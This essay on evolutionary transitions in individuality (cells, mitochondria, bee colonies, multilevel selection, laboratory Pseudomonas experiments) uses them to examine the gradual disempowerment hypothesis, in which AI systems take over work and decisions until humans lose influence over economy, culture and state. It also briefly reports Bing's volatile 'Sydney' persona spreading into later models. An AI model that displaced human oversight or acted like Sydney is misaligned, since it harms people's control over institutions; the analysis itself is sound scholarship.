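# How component organisms lose autonomy in evolutionary transitions, and what that implies for human disempowerment

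## What evolutionary transitions are, and what gradual disempowerment means

An evolutionary transition in individuality is a change in which units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. The cells of a human body descend from single-celled organisms that lived alone. The mitochondria inside those cells, which supply most of their energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Honeybee workers descend from solitary bees whose females each raised their own young. In each case the smaller unit (the part) still exists, often in large numbers, but has lost much of its independence to the larger unit (the whole).

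Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI systems take over the work and decisions for which those institutions now need people. This could happen without a sudden takeover.

Herbert Spencer compared societies with organisms in the nineteenth century, and the idea later fell into disrepute. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes its return over the past two decades, in versions that range from prehistoric tribes to a future union of humans with AI, and ends with a sceptic's view. Whether the biology helps us understand people and AI depends on what happened to cells and bees in these transitions, and on what the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts for people.

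### From genes to colonies

Two books started the modern study of transitions. In *The Evolution of Individuality*, Buss (1987) contrasted animals with plants. Animals seldom reproduce by splitting off pieces of themselves, often die of cancer, and almost always set aside a germ line, the lineage of cells that gives rise to eggs or sperm. Plants show roughly the reverse pattern. Buss argued that both patterns result from conflicts among genetically different cell lineages inside a developing body. On this view, an animal's unity is a product of evolution that biologists have to explain.

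In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight transitions. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives them in order as replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, eukaryotic cells, sexual populations, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies. Two ideas linked the transitions. One was a change in how living things store and transmit information. The other was that units that could replicate independently before a transition could replicate only within something larger after it.

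The two ideas cover different events, and biologists still disagree about which to keep. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, defended both, partly because new kinds of whole tend to need new kinds of inheritance. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, an essay with the same main title as the 1995 book, would keep only the second idea and remove the genetic code, sex and language from the list. Okasha's narrower definition is the useful one for studying lost autonomy, since a new way of storing information need not subordinate anybody. It also excludes human societies, which, as *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes, do not meet the requirement that free-living units merge into a higher-level individual.

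Four transitions carry most of the argument.

The oldest transition joined genes into chromosomes. On the usual account, early genes were separate molecules that replicated inside protocells, simple compartments that grew and divided. A gene that replicated faster than its neighbours could crowd them out, and when a protocell divided, one half could by chance end up without an essential gene. Linking genes on one molecule mostly solves both problems, because the genes replicate together and pass to the same half. Szathmáry describes a model in which chromosomes spread among protocells even though linked genes are copied more slowly. Once linked, a gene could no longer multiply at its own rate.

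The eukaryotic cell, the type with a nucleus that makes up animals, plants and fungi, most likely arose when a bacterium began living inside a host from the archaea, a separate branch of single-celled life. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria. Nobody has settled the order of events. The host may already have been able to engulf other cells when it acquired the bacterium, or that ability may have come later, and in 2015 Szathmáry thought the picture was more obscure than it had been twenty years earlier. There was more agreement that mitochondria gave the cell more energy per gene, which allowed it to support many more genes. Eukaryotic cells later took in photosynthetic bacteria as well, and these became plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants. An amoeba-like organism called *Paulinella* seems to have repeated that step independently about 60 million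 years ago.

Multicellularity has evolved many times. Okasha cites an estimate of at least sixteen origins and Szathmáry gives more than twenty, though only plants, animals and fungi produced the spectacular forms. Cells can form a group by staying together after they divide or by gathering from different places. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) point out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* that every permanently multicellular lineage arose by daughter cells staying together, while gathering has only led to part-time multicellularity.

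In some insect colonies, the parts are whole animals. A honeybee queen lays the eggs, while thousands of workers forage, nurse the young and defend the colony. Biologists call this reproductive division of labour, meaning that some parts reproduce and others only support them. Termites and ants evolved similar arrangements.

According to West and colleagues, a close-knit group has gone through an evolutionary transition only if it meets two conditions. Its members must depend on one another so thoroughly that they can replicate only together, and they must have so little conflict that biologists can treat the group as a single organism with a single interest. Some social aphids don't meet the first condition, because their queens can still breed after an experimenter removes the workers and soldiers. *Melipona* bees don't meet the second, because too many of their larvae develop into would-be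 queens. West and colleagues test for dependence by asking whether breaking up the group would prevent replication. A lion's cells pass this test easily. The test applies only to a defined group. A male lion needs a lioness, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras in order to reproduce, but this does not make the savannah an organism.

Even then, the answer is a matter of degree. Some parasites have lost their mitochondria, and several lineages have lost their plastids, so a union that looks permanent can end after a very long time. How the whole came to prevail over its parts is a question about multilevel selection, meaning natural selection that acts at the same time among parts within a group and among groups.

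### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

The biologist David Queller divided evolutionary transitions into two types. A fraternal transition joins relatives of the same kind, such as the cells of a body or the sisters in a hive. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners, often from different species. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* classifies bodies and insect colonies as fraternal and the eukaryotic cell as egalitarian.

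Relatives of the same kind start with the same abilities, so they first benefit from forming a larger group, which is harder to eat or disperses better, and only later from specialising. Partners of different kinds can complement each other from the start, because each has an ability the other lacks.

The two kinds of transition also differ in what limits conflict. Among relatives, it is mainly kinship. A liver cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but the eggs or sperm carry the same genes, so the liver cell's death doesn't stop those genes from being passed on. Unrelated partners can't pass on each other's genes in this way. In a lichen, which is a fungus living with algae, fungal cells can't produce algae, so the lichen would soon disappear if the algae stopped reproducing. Szathmáry concludes that reproductive division of labour cannot exist in an egalitarian transition. Each partner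 has to keep reproducing, and rough fairness in how much each one reproduces limits conflict.

The word "egalitarian" therefore refers loosely to reproduction, not to equal power. A mitochondrion still leaves descendants, but it does not run the cell. If any transition resembles a union of people and machines, it should be the egalitarian kind, because an AI system is not a relative of the people who use it. The hive is a more popular image for such a union, but its members are related to one another.

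### Three ways to lose autonomy

A part may stop reproducing for itself, stop governing its own behaviour, or become unable to leave because it could not live and reproduce anywhere else. These losses often occur together in a finished transition, but they are distinct, as the examples of a single cell and a single bee show.

A liver cell can divide, but its copies stay in the liver and die with the body, so it does not reproduce for itself. It also does not control when it divides. Signals from other cells govern whether it grows, divides or undergoes apoptosis, an orderly self-destruction. Such signals are much of the reason that fertilised mouse and human eggs, which are about the same size, grow into animals of very different sizes (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002, *Extracellular Control of Cell Division, Cell Growth, and Apoptosis*). Nor can the liver cell leave, because outside the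 body it dies unless a laboratory keeps it alive.

Now suppose that mutations turn it into a cancer cell. It divides regardless of its neighbours' signals, and its lineage multiplies at the expense of the others. It can reproduce again, at least for a while, and has regained a good deal of control over its behaviour. But it still cannot leave the body, so the tumour dies with the patient, except in a few contagious cancers such as the one that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting.

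The worker bee has a different mixture of autonomy. She governs much of her own behaviour. She flies out alone, learns which flowers are worth visiting and finds her way home, and although her nestmates' dances inform her, no bee steers her from one flower to the next. But she has lost reproduction, even though, as the University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution* page explains, workers have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males. A worker even has a genetic reason to lay them, since her relatedness to a son is 0.5 and to a brother only 0.25. (Relatedness measures how much more likely two animals are to share genes than random members of the population.) But other workers destroy about 99 per cent of the eggs that workers lay, and about 99.9 per cent of workers never try to lay any. A worker also leaves the hive every day, but she cannot mate, so she could never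 produce a daughter or found a colony of her own.

Slime moulds show the remaining combination, in which some cells completely lose the ability to reproduce although the species never lost the ability to live as separate cells. The cells can live alone for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only when conditions turn harsh. Some then die forming the stalk.

Of these losses, control over one's own behaviour and the ability to leave matter most for people. Gradual disempowerment does not require people to stop having children. It also involves losing a kind of power that the list leaves out, influence over the whole to which one belongs. A vote, for example, mainly gives the voter a small share in steering everyone's life, rather than control over her own. Liver cells have never had such influence, but honeybee workers arguably do, because together they determine which eggs survive,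 even though hardly any of them reproduce.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) states the hypothesis most fully. Its argument has six steps, and some are more secure than others.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions such as markets and governments currently produce broadly what people want. They call this alignment, meaning a fair match that nothing guarantees. Institutions can be aligned in this sense without being just or satisfying everyone.

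The match comes partly from explicit control, which people exercise when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The rest comes from implicit alignment, which arises because institutions need people's work, thought and cooperation to function, and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment contributes more to the match than it appears to, and that it is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

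The third step is that both supports weaken if AI takes over the work and the thinking. A strike achieves little when the employer can run the plant without the strikers, and consumers have little influence without wages to spend. The fourth step is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. The fifth is that institutions affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to others. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for rules that help it replace more of them. The last step is that if the economy, culture and the state all drift in the same direction, humans end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive, and the loss may be permanent.

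The economic version starts from the fact that people do most of the producing and most of the buying. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and payments to labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to end this arrangement, because firms that hand decisions to AI will outdo firms that insist on human oversight. AI systems can be copied, while human experts take years to train, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for software. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which would do damage before the jobs are automated.

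But the labour share also stayed steady through the introduction of the tractor, the assembly line and the computer, which is some reason to think it might do so with AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complicated ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work and leave people no such work to move into. The economic case depends on that claim. A century of stable figures cannot settle it, because they come from a time when machines could not compete so broadly.

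Kulveit and colleagues describe culture in terms borrowed from biology. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, and some benefit their hosts while others behave more like parasites. But even a harmful ideology has needed living people to carry it, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems remove this limit because they can produce, select and pass on ideas themselves. Their early example is "Sydney", the volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and users found they could easily coax similar behaviour out of models from other companies. The harm was small, but the case shows a cultural pattern persisting partly because machines reproduce it well.

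States offer something close to a historical test of the argument. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need has pushed them to provide schools, rights and representation. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders. In "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, the government depends less on taxing its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can become less responsive to them. This is only partial evidence that dependence matters, because oil money replaces taxes but not soldiers or officials. Norway, which had firm democratic institutions before it found oil, has kept them. So losing one kind of dependence does not by itself disempower citizens, and no state has yet stopped depending on its citizens in all these ways at once.

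Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through dividends or a basic income, while their share of influence shrinks. Elections still take place, but AI systems draft the laws and advise the politicians who pass them. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways have more means of expression than before but remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop producing food and other necessities for customers who have little to spend. For relative disempowerment to become absolute, further assumptions must hold, above all that redistribution fails.

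They argue that redistribution would repair the economy but shift leverage from citizens to the government. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them for revenue.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, without seeking power or malfunctioning. The comparison with evolutionary transitions is tempting because they too, including the origin of the eukaryotic cell, happened without being planned.

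### When a counterpart is real

Okasha warns against assuming in advance that one explanation fits all the transitions. He points out that microbiologists had taken to calling almost any substance a microbe releases a "public good", which implies that it is a burden to make and that neighbours exploit it, without checking whether it was a burden or helped the neighbours at all. The same mistake is at least as easy to make when comparing microbes with people, so such comparisons need care.

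A biological mechanism therefore has a real counterpart in human affairs only if the same cause produces the same effect. For example, worker bees hardly reproduce, partly because other bees destroy their eggs. The fall in birth rates in most rich countries looks faintly similar, but its causes are unrelated.

To apply the test to any mechanism, we ask what subordinates the component, what keeps it subordinate, and what someone could measure. The answers are unusually clear for the worker bee. Other workers subordinate her by destroying her eggs. She stays subordinate because an egg that will almost certainly die is not worth laying. Researchers can count both the eggs that survive and the workers that try to reproduce.

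Human disempowerment is harder to measure, but it can still be measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP alongside a separate share for AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can still follow it. Most of these measures would show that human influence was shrinking, but not why. Labour's share could fall because people had become specialised parts that the economy could not do without, as workers are in a hive, or because the economy no longer needed them. Distinguishing these cases would also require measuring how well the economy or the state still ran when people withdrew their work.

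## How selection shifts from the parts to the whole

A liver cell that stops dividing in response to its neighbours' signals leaves fewer copies of itself than one that ignores them. If natural selection acted only among the cells of one liver, the restrained cells would gradually disappear. They persist because selection also acts among animals, and an animal whose cells ignore such signals is likely to die of cancer before it has many offspring. So selection could favour restrained cells only once it could act on whole animals.

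For selection to act on wholes, they must vary, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them, according to Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Honeybee colonies meet all three conditions. They differ from one another and found new colonies, which resemble the old ones because their members descend from a single queen. A buffalo herd is a harder case. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, asks whether a herd that grows and then splits has reproduced, or whether only the buffalo have. He thinks reproduction comes in degrees. A herd would be near the low end, because animals moving between herds soon weaken any resemblance between a new herd and the one it split from.

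The biologist George C. Williams argued in 1966 that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. This principle, which *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* names after him, explains why the shift to selection among wholes comes first. Groups can form without that shift if each member gains by joining. But traits that benefit the whole at a part's expense, such as a liver cell's restraint, can hardly spread until wholes compete with one another.

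### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price found a way to separate selection between groups from selection within them. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in a group, and let *w* be the group's fitness, meaning its members' average number of offspring divided by the average for the whole population. *The Price Equation Program* gives the change in the overall share of cooperators, for groups of equal size, as:

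change in overall share = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*)

The first term, a covariance, measures selection between groups. It is positive when groups with more cooperators have more offspring per member. In the second term, Δ*p* is the change in the cooperators' share inside a group, and E is the average over all groups. This term measures selection within groups, and it is negative when selfish members do better than the cooperators around them.

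Suppose one group of ten has 8 cooperators and another has 2. Each cooperator's number of offspring is 1 plus the fraction of its group that cooperates, and each selfish member has 20 per cent more offspring than a cooperator in the same group. In the first group, cooperators average 1.8 offspring and selfish members 2.16, so the cooperators' share falls from 80 to 76.9 per cent. In the second group, the averages are 1.2 and 1.44, and the share falls from 20 to 17.2 per cent. Yet the cooperators' share of the two groups combined rises from 50 to 51.5 per cent, because the first group produces 18.72 offspring and the second only 13.92. Selection between groups raises the combined share by 4.4 percentage points, while selection within groups lowers it by 2.9.

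If each group starts with 5 cooperators instead, the groups do not differ, so the covariance is zero. Only selection within groups remains, and the cooperators fall to 45.5 per cent.

Even the first result is temporary. If the two groups keep growing separately, the ratio of selfish members to cooperators rises by a fifth in each group every generation. The cooperators' overall share peaks at 53.4 per cent after three generations, then declines until almost everyone is selfish. To prevent this, groups have to break up from time to time and form new groups that again differ from one another.

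Selection between groups can also occur without producing adaptations for the good of the group. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) uses the equation to argue that groups will look designed for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them. The example doesn't meet this condition, because although selection between groups prevails, selection within groups cancels two thirds of its effect. Gardner also describes a problem with treating a bee colony as a single unit in the equation. Queens and workers differ in how much they reproduce for reasons that have little to do with their genes, so a fair calculation has to compare queens with queens and workers with workers, rather than colonies with colonies.

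Biologists argued for decades about whether selection among groups or selection for helping relatives better explains cooperation. *Price's equation made clear* treats the two as different descriptions of one process, since both follow from the same mathematics. When members of a group are closely related, most of the genetic variation lies between groups, which also makes the covariance large.

### Bottlenecks, migration and shared fate

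The surest way to make groups differ is to start each one from a single cell, as most animals do from a fertilised egg. All the cells of the new body then carry nearly the same genes, and a selfish mutation that arose in the parent's liver is not passed on. If the egg itself carries such a mutation, every cell of the offspring inherits it, so the mutant cells have no cooperative neighbours to exploit.

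Cooperators do better when groups have fewer founders. Suppose the rules of the example apply to many groups, each descended in equal parts from a few founders picked at random from a population that is half cooperators. With one founder per group, the cooperators' overall share rises to 62.5 per cent in a generation. It rises to 53.8 per cent with two founders and 51.0 with three, but falls to 49.6 with four and 47.1 with ten. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* examines a more extreme case, in which cooperators destroy themselves in helping their group. In that case, the two terms of the Price equation balanced at an average of about 1.5 cells per group, and the cooperators could persist only below that.

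Migration has the opposite effect because it makes groups more alike. In the original example, if one cooperator from the first group is exchanged for one selfish member of the second, the groups hold 7 and 3 cooperators. That exchange is enough to turn the cooperators' gain into a loss, and they end the generation at 48.1 per cent.

Differences in membership must also affect how groups fare. The covariance therefore depends on shared fate too, which *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* describes as each member's success depending on the group's. Genes on the same chromosome share a fate almost completely. Policing, in which members stop one another from gaining at the group's expense, can also create a shared fate.

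### Scaffolds

This account contains a circularity. Selection among wholes requires wholes that reproduce, but even a simple many-celled organism reproduces through a complicated process, which biologists would normally explain by selection among wholes. Sometimes an ability that the parts already had solves the problem. Snowflake yeast, which forms branching clusters in the laboratory, reproduces when cells die and a branch breaks off, and single yeast cells could already self-destruct in this way. Where no such ability exists, something outside the group may have to provide a way for it to reproduce.

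Biologists call such an outside condition a scaffold. Rainey imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, so the mats vary. Eventually a mat grows too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat drifts over and colonises the empty reed. In effect, the second mat has reproduced, and its offspring resembles it because a single cell carried its genes across. The spacing of the reeds and the drifting of cells have given the mats variation, reproduction and inheritance, even though no cell has an inherited ability to form a body.

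*Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2020) turns this idea into a mathematical model. Cells grow on patches of food, the food runs out, and at fixed intervals some cells disperse to found new patches. If dispersal comes early, the fastest-growing cells leave the most descendants. If it comes late, fast growers have already exhausted their patch and begun to die, so slower cells leave more descendants, even though they would lose to fast cells on the same patch. With late dispersal, selection in the model can even favour cells that never disperse but help others to do so. This is a rudimentary split between germ cells, which found the next generation, and soma cells, which only support them.

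The patches are still not organisms. If the food were spread evenly, selection among patches would stop at once. For a transition to continue, the groups have to evolve their own ways of doing what the scaffold did. It is also unclear how often this happened in nature. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* presents scaffolding as one of several possible scenarios, in a field with little agreement about what starts a transition.

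### Red and green bacteria

Rainey describes a laboratory demonstration in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal numbers of red and green bacteria from otherwise identical strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. An even mixture glows yellow. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 communities closest to yellow and took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new communities. The other 30 died out. As a control, they ran the same procedure but chose the 30 survivors at random.

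After 35 cycles every control community was green, because green cells grew slightly faster. The communities that Rogers and McConnell had selected for colour were still yellow, the colour of an even mixture, so selection among communities had overcome selection among cells. An even mixture was an advantage only because the experimenters preferred it, which makes the result a clean test of the principle. But it also means that the communities depended entirely on the experimenters. Yellow parents did not yet reliably have yellow offspring, so the experimenters had to keep discarding communities that were the wrong colour.

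*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity* (Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer model of what might happen if such selection went on much longer. The model simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells for 10,000 generations, starting each new community from 15 cells. In every generation, the program removed the 200 communities furthest from purple, an even mix of red and blue. When it removed communities at random instead, purple ones vanished within ten generations.

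Under selection for colour, the communities at first remained mostly red, and purple survived only because the program kept discarding the worst communities. Over thousands of generations, the cells evolved to grow fast enough to fill their container, so they competed for space, and red cells began to limit the number of blue cells without blue cells limiting them in return. By generation 9,000, a community that started with almost any mixture of colours turned purple as it grew.

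Doulcier and colleagues then stopped selecting for colour. Communities of the original cells became a single colour in fewer than ten generations, while the evolved communities stayed close to purple for more than 200, even as new mutations arose. Community-level inheritance had at first depended on the selection procedure, but now it came from the way the cells interacted. This happened only when competition between the colours could evolve. When the model allowed only growth rates to change, red and blue cells evolved to grow equally fast, but nothing corrected chance departures from an even mixture, so the communities still needed selection from outside.

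### Mats that reproduce through cheats

*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) describes a longer experiment that came closer to producing a new kind of individual. It used two forms of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. "Wrinkly" cells make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of a broth, where there is oxygen. Making the glue slows each cell's reproduction. Mutations regularly produce "smooth" cells, which make no glue but still benefit from the oxygen at the surface. Biologists call such cells cheats, and as they multiply the mat weakens and collapses.

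The researchers wondered whether cheats could also be a mat's means of reproduction, since a smooth cell can leave the mat and its descendants can mutate back to the wrinkly form. They set up a two-phase life cycle. For six days, a mat had to stay intact and produce some smooth cells. They then moved only the smooth cells to fresh broth, where the cells had three days to produce wrinkly cells again. A single wrinkly colony founded the next mat.

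In a first trial, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation, mostly because they produced smooth cells too late. The researchers then divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight and let the lines within each population compete. When a line failed, a surviving line from the same population replaced it. A parallel set of lines followed the same schedule, except that the researchers discarded the cheats and passed on wrinkly cells at both stages.

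After ten generations, both sets of lines had become better at producing new mats. In the lines that discarded cheats, the mats also contained more cells, so better cell growth was enough to explain the improvement. In the lines that reproduced through cheats, the number of cells per mat had fallen. These lines had improved by switching more reliably between the two forms, and the change was greatest around day six, when the researchers collected the smooth cells. The evidence for improvement in these lines was not overwhelming (p = 0.039). Selection among groups improved the groups under both life cycles, but it favoured something other than cell growth only in the lines that reproduced through cheats.

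The fittest line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in *mutS*, a DNA-repair gene, made copying errors more common, especially in runs of the same DNA letter. One such run lay in a gene that controls the glue. Adding a letter turned the gene off and made the cell smooth, while removing it turned the gene back on. Restoring the normal *mutS* made the line switch more slowly and less reliably. The switch arose in only one lineage but spread to all eight lines of its population. The experimenters still imposed the single-cell bottleneck, set the timetable and replaced failed lines, but the lineage had begun to control part of its own life cycle.

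### What happens to the parts

When wholes become units of selection, their parts often stop being effective units of selection themselves, a change Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinization". The parts may still vary and multiply, but the whole restricts their reproduction so much that competition among them has little lasting evolutionary effect. In animals, a single-cell bottleneck removes most of the variation among cells in each generation, and the separation of germ from soma means that even a very successful liver cell has no descendants in the next body.

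De-Darwinization is seldom complete, and cancer is not the only exception. In an old oak, branches that split centuries ago carry different mutations, and because each branch makes its own pollen and seeds, some of those mutations can reach the next generation. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes to the cell's nucleus, but they still multiply partly on their own schedule.

### Does the whole's fitness separate from that of its parts?

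The biologist Richard Michod and his colleagues describe the shift as a transfer of fitness. At first, a group's fitness is proportional to that of its cells. As the transition proceeds, Michod argued, the group's fitness "becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components", and may rise while theirs falls. The *Pseudomonas* lines that reproduced through cheats seemed to show this decoupling, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpreted them that way.

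Eight years later, several of the same researchers changed their minds. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, who included Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey, argued that the fitness of parts and wholes can never diverge if both are measured over the same period and in the same conditions. For example, if bodies contain a thousand cells on average and the mix of body sizes stays constant, then when the number of bodies doubles in a year, the number of cells must double too. Bourrat and colleagues prove this for a broad class of models in which groups grow, shrink, die and release single cells. An exception would require groups that could grow or shrink without limit.

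The 2014 experiment measured the fitness of cells and lines over different periods. It counted cells at the end of the six-day mat phase, but measured lines by the new mats they left after a full cycle. Counting cells over several full cycles would have made the comparison fair, but was impractical. Cell numbers did fall, but this did not show that the cells' long-run fitness had fallen.

Bourrat and colleagues prefer to explain such results by trade-offs between traits. A cell that uses resources to hold its group together has fewer left for dividing. The best amount to use this way is zero for a solitary cell but above zero for a cell in a group, so once groups exist, selection moves cells along the trade-off towards slower division and longer-lasting groups. Later, rarer mutations may break the trade-off by improving both traits at once. Bourrat and colleagues propose such breaks as a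 sign that a transition is under way, but accept that trade-offs also break in evolution unrelated to transitions.

The evidence from *Pseudomonas* is suggestive but limited. Of 14 evolved lines, two produced more persistent mats without a drop in cell numbers. Bourrat and colleagues attribute this to the *mutS* switch, but the 2014 sequencing found that switch in only one of the two lines, so the other seems to need a different explanation.

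The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Michod and Deborah Shelton had described the actual fitness of cells and that of colonies as equivalent ways of counting the same thing. By 2020 they favoured using a cell's hypothetical fitness, meaning how well it would do if it could not form a group. Bourrat and colleagues agree that this measure can fall during a transition and that it helps to reveal trade-offs. But they object to the idea that anything passes from the cell to the group, because the hypothetical fitness never existed.

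The hypothetical measure is more useful for studying autonomy, as snowflake yeast illustrates. Its elongated cells pack into a cluster better than its ancestor's round cells, but they would be at a disadvantage living alone. Counting descendants would not reveal this disadvantage, because the cells multiply as fast as the clusters do.

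## Whether selection acts on human societies or on humans joined with AI

Snowflake yeast cells became worse at living alone because selection favoured better clusters. Most people would also fare badly alone, and they depend on far more strangers than their ancestors did. If selection among societies caused this growing dependence, people were already becoming parts of something larger thousands of years before AI.

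### Twelve thousand years of growing societies

In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) tested that idea against archaeology and history. Carmel and Ayelet Shavit had earlier compared the origins of several many-celled organisms and insect colonies and found three changes in common. The whole grew by orders of magnitude, its parts specialised as it grew, and early on the parts became inseparable, or unable to survive and reproduce outside the whole. Carmel looked for the same changes in human history. For each period, Carmel estimated the population and number of occupations of the largest polity, whether a tribe, city-state, empire or nation.

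Twelve thousand years ago the largest polities had hundreds of members. Uruk, in Mesopotamia, had about 40,000 inhabitants at its peak. Egypt had about 900,000 when a single king first united it some 5,100 years ago, and the Persian Empire had at least 17 million about 2,500 years ago. China had passed a billion by 1982. The population of the largest polity grew about ten-million-fold over this period.

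The number of occupations also grew. Prehistoric bands had between two and four, such as hunting, gathering and perhaps toolmaking. The first city-states had more than ten, ancient Egypt more than 60 and the Roman Empire several hundred. A current list from the United States government has 5,412.

Carmel had no data on inseparability and inferred it from specialisation. A potter, a weaver and a clerk who left Uruk together would not have known how to do everything a new society needs. Small groups of farmers could still found one, as Polynesians did when they settled Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in the twelfth or thirteenth century. But Carmel considers inseparability nearly complete in every city-state, kingdom and nation since the first cities.

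In the biological cases, the first specialisation was always reproductive, and it appeared in wholes with only hundreds of parts. People have developed no such specialisation, even in societies of a billion. Carmel's explanation is that a society can change through what its members learn, so none of them has to stop reproducing. This is plausible, but the human case still lacks one of the clearest signs of selection among wholes.

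The figures show that societies grew, but they are weaker evidence of why they grew. Carmel recorded only new highs, so the series for size could not fall. Farming and trade might have produced the same figures by allowing more people to live together, and Carmel accepts that each of the three changes could happen without a transition.

Carmel also argues that inseparability ties people's fate to their society's, which would shift selection towards societies. But a potter in Uruk who could not live outside society could still move to another city, whereas a liver cell cannot move to another body. People who need a society can survive the collapse of their own, as most subjects of fallen empires have done.

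### Why societies may not qualify

Selection can act on societies only if they are distinct enough to succeed or fail separately. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, doubts that they are. McShea treats a group as an entity if its members interact much more with one another than with outsiders. A cell inside its membrane easily meets this standard, but most human groups do not, because one person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, all with different members. Armies have a strict hierarchy, but sergeants are not inside captains the way mitochondria are inside cells.

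Stearns (2007), in *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*, raised a similar doubt and suggested that humans began to move from individual to group selection but stalled when the boundaries between groups became fuzzy. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, summarise the argument that migration reduces the genetic differences between groups and trade makes them depend on one another. Even a little migration can matter, as in the earlier example with two groups of ten.

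McShea's second reason concerns reproduction. Selection can favour things that last longer, grow faster or leave more offspring. A clone of aspen trees, for example, can take over a hillside just by spreading. But selection tests improvements one after another in a spreading clone, and many at once in a population that reproduces. McShea credits reproduction with complex adaptations such as circulatory systems. Societies sometimes split or send out colonists, but they mainly spread, and most have probably never produced a daughter society.

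Rainey agrees, and compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain, where individual squirrels reproduced but their populations did not. For human groups to reproduce, Rainey argues, a government would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to move or to have children with outsiders, split each group that reached some target, and eliminate those that failed. Even then, Rainey expects that the groups would never sustain the system themselves, because individuals would gain by breaking burdensome rules.

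The other two reasons concern the effects that selection among wholes usually has on their parts. First, the parts specialise permanently. A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, but firefighters occasionally become pianists, and almost any small group of people could found a new population. Second, the parts lose structures of their own. An animal's cells have fewer internal structures than free-living single cells, and some insect workers have no ovaries. People have lost nothing comparable. Human brains may have shrunk over the past few thousand years, but McShea does not find this conclusive. These two reasons seem weaker than the others, because selection among societies could change their laws without changing anyone's anatomy.

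McShea calls these judgements impressionistic and names data that would improve them, such as maps of who interacts with whom and counts of how often societies split. The essay also allows that people may be becoming parts of a larger individual in a way unlike any other.

*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) reviews the debate and treats societies' lack of reproduction as decisive. People can depend on one another completely without their society having offspring, so Carmel's inseparability does not make up for this lack. The paper also draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who looked for competing groups among foragers and found no good candidates. Bands whose members lived together differed too little for selection to act on the differences, because people often moved between them. The larger groups that shared a language did not act as units.

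Carmel expects societies to exert more control over their members as they become more complex, and suggests measuring this by the number of new regulations per year or the share of court cases that the state wins against individuals. Nejad Kourki replies that, according to David Graeber and David Wengrow, some of the earliest cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine became complex without so much control from the top. So even if regulations are multiplying, complexity need not be the cause. Nejad Kourki adds that the prediction could be self-fulfilling, because people who believe that losing autonomy is inevitable are less likely to resist.

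### Groups that inherit culture

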